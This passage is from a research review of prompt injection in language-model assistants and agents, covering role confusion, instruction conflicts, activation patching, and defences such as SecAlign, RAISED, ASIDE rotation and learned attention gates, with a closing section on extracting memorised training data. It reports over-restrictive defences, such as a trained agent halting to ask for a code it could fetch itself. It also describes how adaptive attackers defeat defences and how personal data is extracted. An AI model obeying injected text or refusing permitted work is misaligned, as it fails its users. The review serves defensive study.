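Wang and colleagues suspect that models learn these shortcuts because pretraining already makes them good at picking out the first few tokens, while role markers are rare in pretraining data. When several signals fit the training examples, the model may learn whichever is easiest. New training examples can remove each shortcut, but they expect others to replace it. They prefer to change the model's inputs so that every token carries a clearer sign of its source. Their experiments used two roles, a small amount of training, and models with 8 and 9 billion weights. A company's full post-training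 might give models a better grasp of roles.

### When the developer and the user disagree

Models also often follow the wrong instruction when nobody is trying to trick them. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on pairs of simple instructions that can't both be satisfied. For example, the system message might require at least ten sentences and the user's message fewer than five. Under OpenAI's published rules at the time, models should follow the developer's instruction, which here is the one in the system message. The test combined 100 writing tasks with six kinds of conflict, each in both directions, for a total of 1,200 cases.

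The models followed 75 to 91 percent of the instructions when they received them one at a time. In a conflict, they satisfied only the system's instruction in 9.6 to 45.8 percent of cases on average, depending on the model. Sometimes a model remarked that its instructions contradicted each other, which lets us compare what it noticed with what it did. The last three columns below come from the simplest version of the test, and all figures are percentages:

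| Model | Followed system, average | Mentioned the conflict | Then followed system | Then followed user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.4 | 20.3 | 30.7 | 37.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.9 | 2.7 | 50.0 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.8 | 2.2 | 46.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 12.0 | 47.9 | 0.7 |

In the remaining cases, the model satisfied neither instruction. A sixth model, Qwen2.5-7B, almost never mentioned a conflict.

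The Llama models often noticed the contradiction and followed the user anyway. This looks like a failure to obey the developer, but a model can notice that two instructions conflict without correctly representing which one came from the developer. When the GPT-4o models mentioned the conflict, they almost never followed the user. Geng and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI training its models to rank instructions.

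Another of their experiments suggests that misjudging who is speaking is part of the problem. In the simplest version, Llama-3.1-70B followed the system's instruction 14.2 percent of the time. When the researchers added a rule about which constraint took priority, the rate rose to 33.0 percent. When they also labelled the constraints so that the model could tell which one the rule referred to, it rose to 75.8 percent. The model could mostly follow a priority rule once it no longer had to work out the priority from role markers, though the labels may just have drawn attention to the rule.

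Some failures had little to do with whether models misjudged who was speaking or knew and complied. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, whichever the system message required. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because lowercase is so common in training text. In the 2026 version of their paper, they add that appeals to authority, expertise or consensus influenced the models more than system and user roles did. They think models learn these social cues in pretraining. Ye and colleagues similarly found that the wording of a text could matter more than its marker.

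These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Conflicts over formatting are also only a rough guide to injection, since the developer and the user both have some authority and Dana has none. Ye and colleagues tested their probes on gpt-oss-20b with 160 conflicts built from the same prompts. The balance between system and user scores, measured before the model wrote anything, predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction, with an AUC of 0.74. Given one case where the model followed the user and one where it didn't, the measure ranked the two correctly 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 59 percent for the number of tokens alone. So perceived roles seem to matter in these conflicts but leave much of the outcome unexplained.

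Researchers can sometimes change which side a model takes by altering its internal vectors. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues) found that Llama-3.1-8B followed the system in only 10 percent of conflicts. A linear probe could predict which side the model would take with 97 percent balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes), compared with about 80 percent for predictions from basic information about each case. The researchers then raised compliance with the system from 13.2 to 53.0 percent by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal vectors as it runs.

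This shows that the model has an internal signal related to the outcome, and that changing its vectors can often shift the outcome toward the system's instruction. But a signal that predicts which instruction the model will follow doesn't establish whom the model takes the author to be, since a model that had mixed up the two authors would also have such a signal.

### Changing the outcome late in the network

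Wen and colleagues offer the best evidence that a model can register an attack and still comply. In their customer-service test, they used activation patching to find out where in the network an intervention could change the outcome:

1. They ran the model on attacks that it resisted and averaged its vectors at one layer, at the last token of the prompt.
2. They ran it on an attack that it obeyed and replaced the vector at the same place with this average.
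3. They let the model continue and checked whether it now resisted.

In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the patch reversed 3.6 percent of cases at layer 1, 15.5 percent at layer 16 and 90.5 percent at layer 24. In the main tests, patching at the most effective layer reversed 77 to 92 percent of cases. Patching had little effect in the first 44 percent of any model's layers, although classifiers could detect the attacks from the first layer.

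Wen and colleagues also tested other replacements, because any large change to a vector might disrupt a model enough to stop an attack. The clearest comparison used prompts that the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted across repeated samples. Without a patch, the model resisted 57 percent of the time. Patching in the average from resistant runs at layer 24 raised this to 93 percent. The average from obedient runs left the rate at 54 percent, and a random change of the same size lowered it to 15 percent, so the effect depended on what the vector contained.

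The weak effect of patching early layers doesn't show that those layers are unimportant, because the patch changes only the last token. The tokens of the attack itself are unchanged, and attention in later layers can carry their information back to the last token. The results therefore don't establish that the model recognises the attack early and decides to obey it late. Layer 24 also doesn't seem to compute the decision by itself. Replacing only its attention output reversed 21.4 percent of cases, and replacing only the output of its other main part reversed the same share. Wen and colleagues therefore describe layer 24 as a point of leverage, where the model has already built up most of the signal.

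Early detection is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the early signal seems to consist mostly of spelling and word choice. Wen and colleagues found that a first-layer detector was noticeably worse than one at layer 24 at telling attacks from harmless questions with similar vocabulary. When they replaced letters in the attacks with similar-looking digits, the first-layer detector caught only 13.3 percent of them, while the layer-24 detector caught them all.

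The result for indirect injection is inconclusive. When the model had obeyed injections in knowledge-base entries, patching in the average from resisted injections reversed at most 43.3 percent of cases, and patching in a random vector worked equally well. Wen and colleagues think the average mostly reflected topic rather than resistance because the entries covered so many topics.

The researchers patched the average activation from resisted direct attacks into the 44 cases where the model had obeyed injections in support tickets, which reversed 95.5 percent of them. This suggests that a late intervention can also work on indirect injections, but the set was small and worded differently. The patched model also refused, whereas Maria would still want her summary. The patch may have made the model more inclined to refuse without correcting any mistake about the source.

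### Detecting an attack and attributing text

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments measured different things. In Wen and colleagues' main experiment, the attacks and the harmless questions all came in the user's message, so a classifier that separated them was detecting attacks rather than identifying who wrote the text. Dana's request for a rhyme might not look like an attack, but it still has no authority over the assistant. Ye and colleagues' role probes don't measure whether the model recognises an attack. A model could register a sentence as suspicious and also treat it as something Maria typed, since users type suspicious things too.

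The studies also cover different kinds of model. The late-layer effect was strongest in models that answer without writing out their reasoning. When Wen and colleagues turned reasoning on in Qwen3-4B, the best patch reversed only 21 percent of cases. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only some of its weights for each token, the best patch reversed 6 percent, compared with 4 percent for a random patch. Ye and colleagues found clear role confusion in a reasoning version of that model. So there is little evidence of a late decision to comply in the one design that both groups tested.

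It is also missing for agents. Wen and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on simulated agent tasks with injections in tool results. A classifier perfectly distinguished injected results from clean ones from the first layer, but patching did no better than a random change at any layer. They suggest that an agent's choice develops over many generated tokens, so changing one token isn't enough. Maria's assistant is also an agent, so the clear result from the customer-service test may not apply to it. The probe results are similarly limited, because all four models had 20 to 120 billion weights and only gpt-oss-20b was used in the 1,000 agent trials.

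A better test would change the model's representation of the source without changing any words. Researchers could find the direction in which a tool marker shifts the vectors of neutral text, then push the vectors of Dana's command further in that direction. If the model then stopped obeying the command but still summarised the email properly, misattribution probably caused the obedience. If the push clearly changed the perceived source but the model obeyed as before, it was failing to act on its representation of the source.

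Steering experiments would need random directions for comparison. *Who is In Charge?* tried to use steering to restore the system message's authority. The steering instead strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed more likely to follow, and even random directions increased compliance. A change in behaviour after steering therefore isn't enough to show that the researchers corrected how the model identified the speaker.

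The answer also affects how much developers can expect from training models to reason about authority. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues have the model think about how a user's prompt relates to higher-priority instructions before it responds. This could help a model that correctly represents who wrote each instruction but doesn't act on that information. But a model that has already mistaken Dana's sentence for Maria's could reason correctly about whom to obey and still write the poem.

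## Can separation of instructions and data be built into a model?

If models follow the instructions in Dana's email because the network treats her words and Maria's alike, then a network that treats them differently should follow Dana's less often. Training a network without changing its architecture should help only up to a point. Researchers have tried both approaches, sometimes on the same models with the same training examples, and these comparisons are the most direct test of the architecture view so far.

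### Training the usual design

The instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, ranks the sources of instructions and puts plain data at the bottom. The model is trained to follow a request from a low-ranking source only if it fits the purpose of the higher-ranking instructions. Maria asked for a summary and didn't mention rhyme, so the model should prefer a plain summary. If she had asked it to follow the email's instructions, the same training would favour the poem.

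StruQ, short for structured queries, separates instructions from data more strictly. Software puts the instruction and the data between separate markers, and some training examples have a command inserted into the data. The example response never follows that command, so the model learns to give a higher probability to responses that follow only the original instruction.

SecAlign, a later method, also gives the model a response to avoid. Each example pairs the plain summary with the poem, and training lowers

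loss = − log σ( β [ log (p(good) / p₀(good)) − log (p(bad) / p₀(bad)) ] ),

where p is a response's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the original model, β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Doubling the probability of the summary and halving that of the poem lowers the loss by a certain amount. Leaving the summary alone and cutting the poem to a quarter lowers it by exactly the same amount. The loss therefore pushes the two responses apart without requiring the model to stay the same in other respects.

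SecAlign works well against attacks written in advance. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained with SecAlign. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 2.1 percent of the time, compared with 23.1 percent for the original model. *Learning to Inject* (2026) also reports that attacks built from fixed templates almost never worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B.

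But the training also taught the model to ignore some legitimate questions. People often put a few solved examples in a prompt before the real question. With one solved example, the original model answered 93.7 percent of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, and the SecAlign model answered 2.0 percent. The SecAlign model often answered an example instead of the final question. In a conversation about Thai food, it ignored an input about chocolate chip cookies and wrote a recipe for pad Thai. When the user then asked why it's a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, the model went back to the recipe.

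Each training example contained one real instruction, followed by data with an injection in it. A model can do well on these examples by obeying the first instruction and treating everything after it as data, much like the position shortcut that Wang and colleagues found. Shilov and colleagues think more varied examples would probably help.

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) found a different shortcut. Models trained against injections still used tool results as information but became reluctant to act on them. In one example, a user told an agent to change a password and to finish the job without asking for help. The agent could get the verification code through its own tools. The original model fetched the code and used it, while the trained one stopped and asked the user for it.

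Like Peng and colleagues' *SecOPD*, their method, also called RAISED, trains a model to behave as if the injection weren't there. The original model invents tasks that require tools, solves them, and then writes injections to insert into the tool results. Many of the tasks can be completed only by following an instruction in a tool result. For every token of a solution, software stores the probabilities q that the original model gave without an injection. A copy of the model then processes the same task, sometimes with the injection added, and training lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the copy's own probabilities. Qi and colleagues used the same measure to compare tuned models with their base models. Since some of the tasks have no injection, training also penalises changes in the copy's ordinary behaviour.

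On Gemma-4-12B, a recent open model from Google, RAISED reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 39.5 to 1.0 percent. The share of tasks the agent completed without an attack fell only from 84.5 to 83.5 percent. SecAlign reduced attack success to about the same level (1.1 percent), but the agent completed 77.3 percent of tasks. The difference in task completion was larger on AgentDyn, a benchmark where documents can contain instructions that the agent should follow. The agent completed 60.0 percent of those tasks with RAISED and 45.6 percent with SecAlign, compared with 61.7 percent for the original model.

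Dhouib and colleagues also held the training data fixed and changed only the loss. Attack success on AgentDyn was between 1.5 and 2.3 percent with every loss, but the share of tasks completed was 17.5 percent after plain imitation of good responses, 48.6 percent with SecAlign's loss and 55.5 percent with their own. So a model can reach a low attack success rate in several ways, including by making very little use of tool results.

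### Giving data tokens their own vectors

All these methods rely on markers at the edges of a message, so the model's layers have to carry each marker's information to the words inside it.

Instructional segment embeddings, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, label every token instead. For each role, the model learns one extra vector and adds it to every token with that role:

input vector = vector for the token + vector for the role.

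Dana can't change the label by typing something clever, because the software assigns it according to where the text came from.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, replaced the addition with a rotation. Their design works as follows:

1. The company that deploys the model labels each piece of text as instruction or data. An email service would label Maria's request as instruction and every email as data.
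2. The model looks up each token's vector in its table as usual.
3. It leaves the vectors of instruction tokens alone and rotates those of data tokens by 90 degrees.
4. The layers then process all the vectors together, as in any other transformer.

To rotate a vector, the software splits its entries into pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). Suppose vectors had only two entries and the vector for "send" was (3, 1). In Maria's request the model would use (3, 1), and in Dana's email it would use (−1, 3). Their dot product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so they are at right angles. In a longer vector, each pair also contributes zero, so the dot product is always zero.

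The rotation also preserves how data tokens relate to each other. If "mail" has the vector (2, 2), its dot product with "send" is 8. After rotation the vectors are (−2, 2) and (−1, 3), and their dot product is still 8. Words with similar meanings therefore still have similar vectors inside the email, and the model can reuse most of what it learned in pretraining. The rotation is fixed and adds no weights, but the model needs further training to learn what the rotation means.

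Other angles are possible. For a vector v and its rotated copy,

v · rotated v = |v|² cos θ,

where |v|² is 10 in the example above. The result is about 7.1 at 45 degrees, 0 at 90 and −10 at 180. Zverev and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-8B with eight angles from 22.5 to 180 degrees. The separation score rose as the angle approached 90 degrees, where it reached 71.4 percent, and fell again beyond that. Distance alone can't explain this, because the two vectors are furthest apart at 180 degrees. At that angle they lie on the same line, though, which may make it harder for the model to treat them as different kinds of thing.

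### What the rotation changed

Zverev and colleagues started from six base models with 7 to 13 billion weights and trained each on about 52,000 ordinary instruction-tuning examples. None of the examples contained an attack. They gave the same training to a standard version and a version with segment embeddings. The standard version also had markers around the data and a prompt that stated which part was data, so the rotation had to beat a reasonable alternative. These are the results for four of the models, in percent:

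| Model | Separation: standard | Separation: segment embeddings | Separation: rotation | Utility: standard | Utility: segment embeddings | Utility: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 | 38.8 | 36.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 57.3 | 66.3 |

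The rotation raised separation in all six models, by 12 to 44 percentage points. Utility held up less well in the two models missing from the table, falling from 70.3 to 63.0 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0 to 25.3 percent in Mistral 7B, which had the largest gain in separation. The segment embeddings gave no consistent benefit.

Ordinary tuning had already raised the scores of the four standard models in the table, for example from 33.1 percent to 45.3 percent for Qwen3. This is evidence against the instruction-tuning argument, since nothing in the tuning examples trained the models to resist commands in data. It isn't decisive, because the base models had never encountered the markers.

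Attacks also succeeded less often, though the improvement was uneven. On one set of attacks hidden in ordinary text, the average success rate across the six models fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent. On another set, taken from the StruQ research, it fell from 45.6 to 28.1 percent. Most of the second drop came from three models. On Qwen3 the rate fell from 47.0 to 8.1 percent, while on Llama 2 7B it fell only from 44.3 to 43.7 percent.

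An experiment by Zverev and colleagues gives strong evidence that, at least in a model that marks data by rotating its token vectors, the marking affects which text the model obeys. They took 1,000 items with a stray request in the data and gave the request's tokens unrotated vectors, as if they were instructions. The model carried out the request almost twice as often, although its wording and the surrounding text hadn't changed.

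However, distinguishing instructions from data didn't guarantee that a model would resist attacks. In the rotated Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly from the start of the network, and almost as well in later layers. Yet attacks from the StruQ set succeeded 41.3 percent of the time, compared with 43.3 percent against the standard version. The information was available, but ordinary training examples had put little pressure on the model to use it.

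This also bears on Pant and colleagues' impossibility argument, which relies partly on the overlap between the vectors of trusted and untrusted text. The rotation removes that overlap at the input, yet attacks still work, so being able to recover the source of the text is evidently not enough to stop them.

ASIDE has done badly with agents, which are a harder case. When Shilov and colleagues applied it to gpt-oss-20b, the model mostly lost the ability to call tools. It completed only 10 percent of AgentDojo tasks and almost none on three other benchmarks. Three of the researchers had worked on ASIDE itself, and the team tried several ways of adapting the method and kept the best one, so carelessness seems unlikely to explain the result. ASIDE changes all the model's weights, and its training examples were single exchanges without tools. Zverev and colleagues had deliberately limited their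 claims to single exchanges. Training on conversations with tools might fix the problem, but until someone does this, ASIDE isn't an option for Maria's assistant.

### Controlling attention instead

Shilov and colleagues' own design changes how the layers move information between tokens. Each attention layer contains many heads, which calculate attention separately with their own queries, keys and values. Some heads help the model follow instructions, and others do different jobs, such as copying text. The researchers wanted to reduce the influence of Dana's email on the instruction-following heads while letting the others use it.

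They gave each head a set of gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. The attention weight from position i to position j becomes

a(i,j) ∝ exp(s(i,j)) × gate(source of i, source of j),

and the weights still sum to one. Suppose a head scores one of Maria's tokens and one of Dana's equally, so each would normally get half of its attention. With gates of 1 for Maria and 0.1 for Dana, Maria's token gets 1/1.1, or about 91 percent. If all the gates are equal they cancel out, and the head works as it did before.

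In Llama-3.3-70B, training adjusts only the 46,080 gates, while SecAlign adjusts 349 million numbers. Shilov and colleagues trained both versions on the same pairs of good and bad responses, so the comparison is a fair test of the design's effect. The gated model avoided SecAlign's odd failures and answered 93.2 percent of the mathematics problems correctly when the prompt included one solved example.

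Turning down all untrusted text uniformly works much less well than using learned gates. Shilov and colleagues tested the uniform approach on gpt-oss-20b with one fixed gate for every head. At the strongest setting, untrusted tokens kept about 4 percent of their normal weight relative to other text. Fewer than 0.4 percent of attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded, but the agent completed only 22.6 percent of its tasks there and 2.7 percent on AgentDyn. With learned gates, it completed 59.6 percent of the AgentDojo tasks, and 1.1 percent of attacks succeeded. An assistant has to read the email to be useful, so the benefit depends on learning which heads should have access to it.

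Most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority learned to attend to it more. The minority seem to help the model detect attacks. When Shilov and colleagues kept only those heads' gates, the model flagged 28.2 percent of injected emails to the user, up from 11.0 percent without gates. With all the gates on, it flagged 3.1 percent, so Maria would get her summary but would probably never learn that Dana had attempted an attack.

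The gates also made the model classify tool results as tool results more accurately, as measured by Ye and colleagues' role probes. But in one test, AgentDyn, the gated Llama completed 18.3 percent of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 33.7 percent for the original. Some of those tasks require following instructions in documents, so a model that treats all documents as data could be expected to struggle with them.

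### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Almost all the figures so far come from fixed attacks, written without knowledge of the defence. The earlier test of 12 published defences showed that such figures are a poor guide to what happens when an attacker can study the target.

Shilov and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same models. For the adaptive one, they trained a second language model by reinforcement learning to write injections, rewarding it when the target called the attacker's tool. They then tried its injections on 100 new cases. The table gives the success rate in percent for the fixed attacks and for the strongest of several trained attackers:

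| Model | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0 | 97 |
| gpt-oss-20b with SecAlign | 0 | 85 |
| gpt-oss-20b with gates | 0 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16 | 99 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign | 5 | 82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with gates | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0 | 36 |

The first row also tests the instruction hierarchy, because OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to follow one. The fixed attacks never worked, but the adaptive attack nearly always did. With only the fixed attacks, all three versions of this model would have seemed equally safe.

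The figures for the gated models are probably too low. The attacker trained against the gated gpt-oss-20b learns from its successes, but it had few to learn from because only 3.2 percent of its practice attempts succeeded. The attack that reached 10 percent had practised on the SecAlign version instead. When Shilov and colleagues set the model to reason less before acting, the best attack succeeded 36 percent of the time.

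They also tried an attack that uses the model's internal numbers, which anyone can do with an openly published model. With the gates, the attacker needed about three times as much computing power to succeed in half of the cases. This makes the attack harder, but a determined attacker could still carry it out.

Shilov and colleagues say their design resists adaptive attacks better than ASIDE does. For agents, this comparison is hard to interpret because their test counts any response without a tool call as a failed attack, and the ASIDE model rarely called tools, even for legitimate requests.

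Nobody yet knows how well RAISED would withstand adaptive attacks. Dhouib and colleagues tried one, but against most of the models it never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. They don't count this as evidence of resistance, and they're right not to, given the results of the attacker trained on the gated model.

Good models now resist most fixed attacks, even without a special defence. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, obeyed 5.8 percent of AgentDojo's attacks before any extra training. Either training with RAISED or marking the untrusted text in the prompt reduced this to 0.9 percent. On Gemma, the same marking raised the rate slightly, from 39.5 to 43.9 percent, since markers help only a model that has learned to use them.

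For commercial models, the evidence on adaptive attacks is thin. The 36 percent success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna looks like progress, though the tests may have differed in other ways, since the same type of attack had earlier reached 92 percent against models in the GPT-5 series and 77 percent against Claude Sonnet 4. Attacks trained on gpt-oss-20b never worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, but they worked up to 91 percent of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The failures on Claude are weak evidence of robustness, because nobody had adapted the attacks to it.

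### What a partial gain implies about the cause

Two experiments that each changed one thing and held the rest fixed show that the way the standard transformer architecture handles input contributes to prompt injection. Zverev and colleagues changed only the vectors of data tokens, and separation improved in every model. Shilov and colleagues used SecAlign's training examples with a different mechanism, and the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from above 80 percent to 10 percent or less.

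It would be a mistake to conclude that the architecture accounts for some fixed share of the problem, such as the 87 points between 97 and 10. Suppose that obeying an injection takes two steps:

P(obey) = P(the command reaches the heads that follow instructions) × P(the model acts on it once it does).

Gates lower the first factor, and training can lower the second. Cutting either factor to a tenth cuts the attack rate to a tenth, so separate experiments on the two factors could each seem to show that the factor tested causes 90 percent of the problem.

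Training a model with the usual design can achieve a lot, as *SecOPD* showed. Peng and colleagues used a different adaptive attack from Shilov and colleagues, so we can't tell from their results which method is better. But SecAlign seems to have failed against adaptive attacks because of its particular training, not because of a limit on training in general.

The new designs don't work without suitable training either. Before training, the gates are all equal and have no effect. The rotated vectors mark which tokens are data, but Llama 3.1 still obeyed many instructions in the data after training on ordinary examples. Both designs give the model a label that Dana can't forge, but the model still has to learn from examples what the label should mean.

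Neither design provides the guarantee that a parameterised query does, because ASIDE's layers still mix trusted and untrusted text freely and a gate never closes completely. The experiment with a single gate for every head shows why researchers haven't just closed them all. The agent became unable to do its job long before attacks stopped succeeding. Pant and colleagues list three kinds of system that escape their impossibility argument: separate networks for trusted and untrusted text that communicate only through a restricted channel, attention that strictly forbids untrusted text from reaching the positions that control the model's actions, and a check on those actions outside the model.

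## Does memorisation come from the training objective or from repeated data?

Separating instructions from data doesn't affect text that a model memorised in training. The pretraining argument is that the training objective causes this memorisation, because storing a passage helps a model predict it. But this benefit grows with the number of copies in the training data, so repetition could equally be the cause. Researchers can test the two explanations by changing either the objective or the amount of repetition while keeping the other fixed.

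### Training a model to fill in the middle

Fill-in-the-middle training changes the objective slightly. Software cuts a document at two random points, moves the middle piece to the end, and marks the joins with reserved tokens. "Four score and | seven years ago | our fathers" becomes "Four score and | our fathers | seven years ago". The model still predicts one token at a time from the tokens before it, but when it reaches the middle piece, it has already processed the text on both sides. Models that help programmers insert code into existing files, such as Code Llama, use this kind of training.

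In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) tested how fill-in-the-middle training affects memorisation. They pretrained two models of the same design, each with 3 billion weights, on the same text of about 103 billion tokens. About 5 percent of the tokens came from excerpts of old books, each of which appeared between 1 and 128 times. One model was trained on all the text in its original order. For the other, they cut up and rearranged half of the web pages and every book excerpt, with new cutting points for each copy. The two models did about equally well on general tests.

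The researchers then gave each model 100 tokens from a book and calculated the probability of the next 32. They called a passage extractable if this probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average of about 81 percent per token. Of roughly 337,000 passages, 3,279 were extractable from the left-to-right model and 2,230 from the other, about a third fewer.

The two models responded differently to repetition, which these totals don't show. The left-to-right model's extraction rate rose quickly with the first copies and then levelled off. The other model's rate started lower but rose roughly in proportion to the number of copies, so it overtook the left-to-right model's rate on short passages with many copies. For passages of 20 to 50 tokens, the number of copies needed to overtake it increased with length.

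Von Arx and Dieudonné think this is because every left-to-right copy trains the model on the same sequence of predictions, so it learns to predict long exact stretches with near certainty. Copies cut in different places train it on different predictions. The fill-in-the-middle model reproduced fewer passages exactly but was slightly better at recovering them partially.

The model also still depended heavily on the text before a gap. In one test with 100 tokens of context, its perplexity on the missing text was 27.9 when all the context came before the gap and 60.2 when it all came after.

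So the form of the objective affects how much text an attacker can extract, and in what form. But fill-in-the-middle training is still next-token prediction on rearranged text, so we can't infer from this comparison what would happen without next-token prediction.

### Training a model to fill gaps in any order

Diffusion language models are a bigger change. During training, software hides a random share t of the tokens, and the model predicts all the hidden ones from the visible ones on either side. The loss is

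loss = average over t of [ (1/t) × Σ −log₂ p(x(i) | visible tokens) ],

where the sum runs over the hidden positions i, and t is drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

A diffusion model that hasn't stored Dana's ten-digit phone number has a loss of about 3.32 bits on each hidden digit, because the visible digits don't help it guess the others. On average 10t digits are hidden, so the total is 33.2t bits, which the objective divides by t to give 33.2 bits. A left-to-right model that hasn't stored the number has the same loss. Storing it therefore reduces the loss equally for both models, and the loss alone gives no reason to expect less memorisation from a diffusion model.

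In practice, though, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) extracted much less training data from a diffusion model than from a left-to-right model in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*. They pretrained both models, each with 1.1 billion weights, on the same data with the same tokenizer and set-up. They then trained both for one pass over emails from the energy company Enron and tested whether the models could complete each email address given the 100 tokens before it.

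An address counted as recovered if 10,000 attempts would have at least an even chance of producing it, which requires a chance of about 1 in 14,000 per attempt. Out of 3,000 addresses, 213 were recovered from the left-to-right model and 16 from the diffusion model. For phone numbers, the counts were 5 and 0.

The diffusion result depends on whether the model fills all the gaps in one step or fills a few at a time, adding them to the visible text before continuing. Suppose a model has stored "dana.lee" and "omar.diaz" and assigns them equal probability. If it fills in both halves at once, it samples each half independently and writes "dana.lee" only a quarter of the time. If it fills in the first half and then uses it to predict the second, it writes "dana.lee" half of the time.

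Luo and colleagues prove more generally that filling in fewer tokens per step, in the same order, can't make exact recovery less likely, as long as extra correct context never makes the remaining tokens harder to guess. The model recovered the 16 addresses by filling in one token at a time, but recovered none in a single step. Failing to recite a text in one step is therefore poor evidence that a diffusion model hasn't stored it.

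Other details of the experiment make the gap between 213 and 16 a doubtful measure of how much the two models stored. Each model was given the text before an address and had to produce what follows, which is what a left-to-right model is trained to do. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the gap. They also used addresses from one pass of later training on emails, not from pretraining, and didn't vary how often an address occurred.

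A larger diffusion model, LLaDA-8B, recovered 179 addresses after the same training on emails. This isn't a matched comparison with the left-to-right model, because LLaDA-8B had 8 billion weights rather than 1.1 billion and had processed about 150 times as many tokens in pretraining. But it shows that diffusion models can reproduce a substantial amount of training text.

### Inserting a passage a chosen number of times

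Early evidence on repetition came mostly from text that happened to occur often. Von Arx and Dieudonné cite two studies from 2022. Lee and colleagues found that removing duplicates reduced verbatim recitation, and Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of copies of a passage predicted whether a model would regenerate it. But the text that people copy most often, such as software licences, also tends to be formulaic, so counting copies in ordinary data can't fully separate the effect of repetition from the effect of predictability.

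In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by randomly assigning each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. The texts included book passages, made-up biographies and exam questions. They deleted any matching documents from ordinary web text, inserted the copies and pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on the result. Together, the copies made up at most 0.08 percent of the training data.

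One of their tests takes an inserted text and a text of the same kind that the model never received, and checks whether the inserted one has the lower loss. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. These are the results for the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens, in percent:

| Kind of text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
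| Passages from unpopular books | 53.9 | 55.6 | 73.2 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Invented biographies | 53.8 | 65.2 | 89.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Exam questions | 52.9 | 62.8 | 85.7 | 100 | 100 |

The objective, the model and the kind of text are the same across each row, so the number of copies must cause the difference. Based on the table, if developers removed every extra copy of a passage that occurred 256 times, the result should fall from 100 percent to about 54 percent.

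The test measures whether the model retains a trace of the passage, which requires less memorisation than reciting it. On Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens had a measurably lower loss at 4 copies, but verbatim recitation only began to increase at 16 copies.

Removing exact duplicates may also miss repeated facts. The researchers trained another set of models on biographies that a language model had reworded, so that each copy was different. An attacker could still extract personal details from these models. When each biography had many copies, an attacker who knew only a person's name did better against the larger of these models than against the one trained on exact copies. Deleting identical pages therefore wouldn't protect Dana's phone number if a hundred different pages mention it.

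### The same copies in different conditions

Memorisation also depends on how much other data the model is trained on. When Wei and colleagues increased the training data from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens and kept the number of inserted copies the same, the 8-billion-weight model memorised the inserted text less on nearly all tests. They recommend diluting sensitive text with more data as well as removing duplicates. The larger model memorised more at the same number of copies, so a developer who enlarges both the model and its training data may not reduce memorisation much.

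The effect of dilution seems to conflict with the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which extra clean text gave no protection. This may be because clean text rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, whereas a book passage or a biography shares most of its words and phrases with other documents, and training on those may gradually overwrite what the model stored.

Memorisation also depends on when the text appears in training. In models with 1 billion weights, text inserted only during the first quarter of training was not measurably memorised by the end. Text inserted only during the last quarter was easier to extract than the same text spread over the whole of training. This fits the evidence from Eichin and colleagues that models need repeated exposure to restore what other updates erase.

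### Targeted extraction in two public models

These experiments planted text in the training data, but *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) studied text that was already there. It used base models whose complete training data are public and searchable, including Comma (7 billion weights) and OLMo 3 (32 billion).

For targeted extraction, they took 1,000 documents from each model's training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. They made ten attempts per document. This table groups the documents by how often the full 100 tokens occur in the training data:

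| Occurrences | Comma: documents | Comma: attempts that succeeded | OLMo 3: documents | OLMo 3: attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 938 | 0.9% | 86 | 0.2% |
| 2 to 9 | 36 | 1.1% | 703 | 0.9% |
| 10 or more | 26 | 48.5% | 211 | 2.8% |

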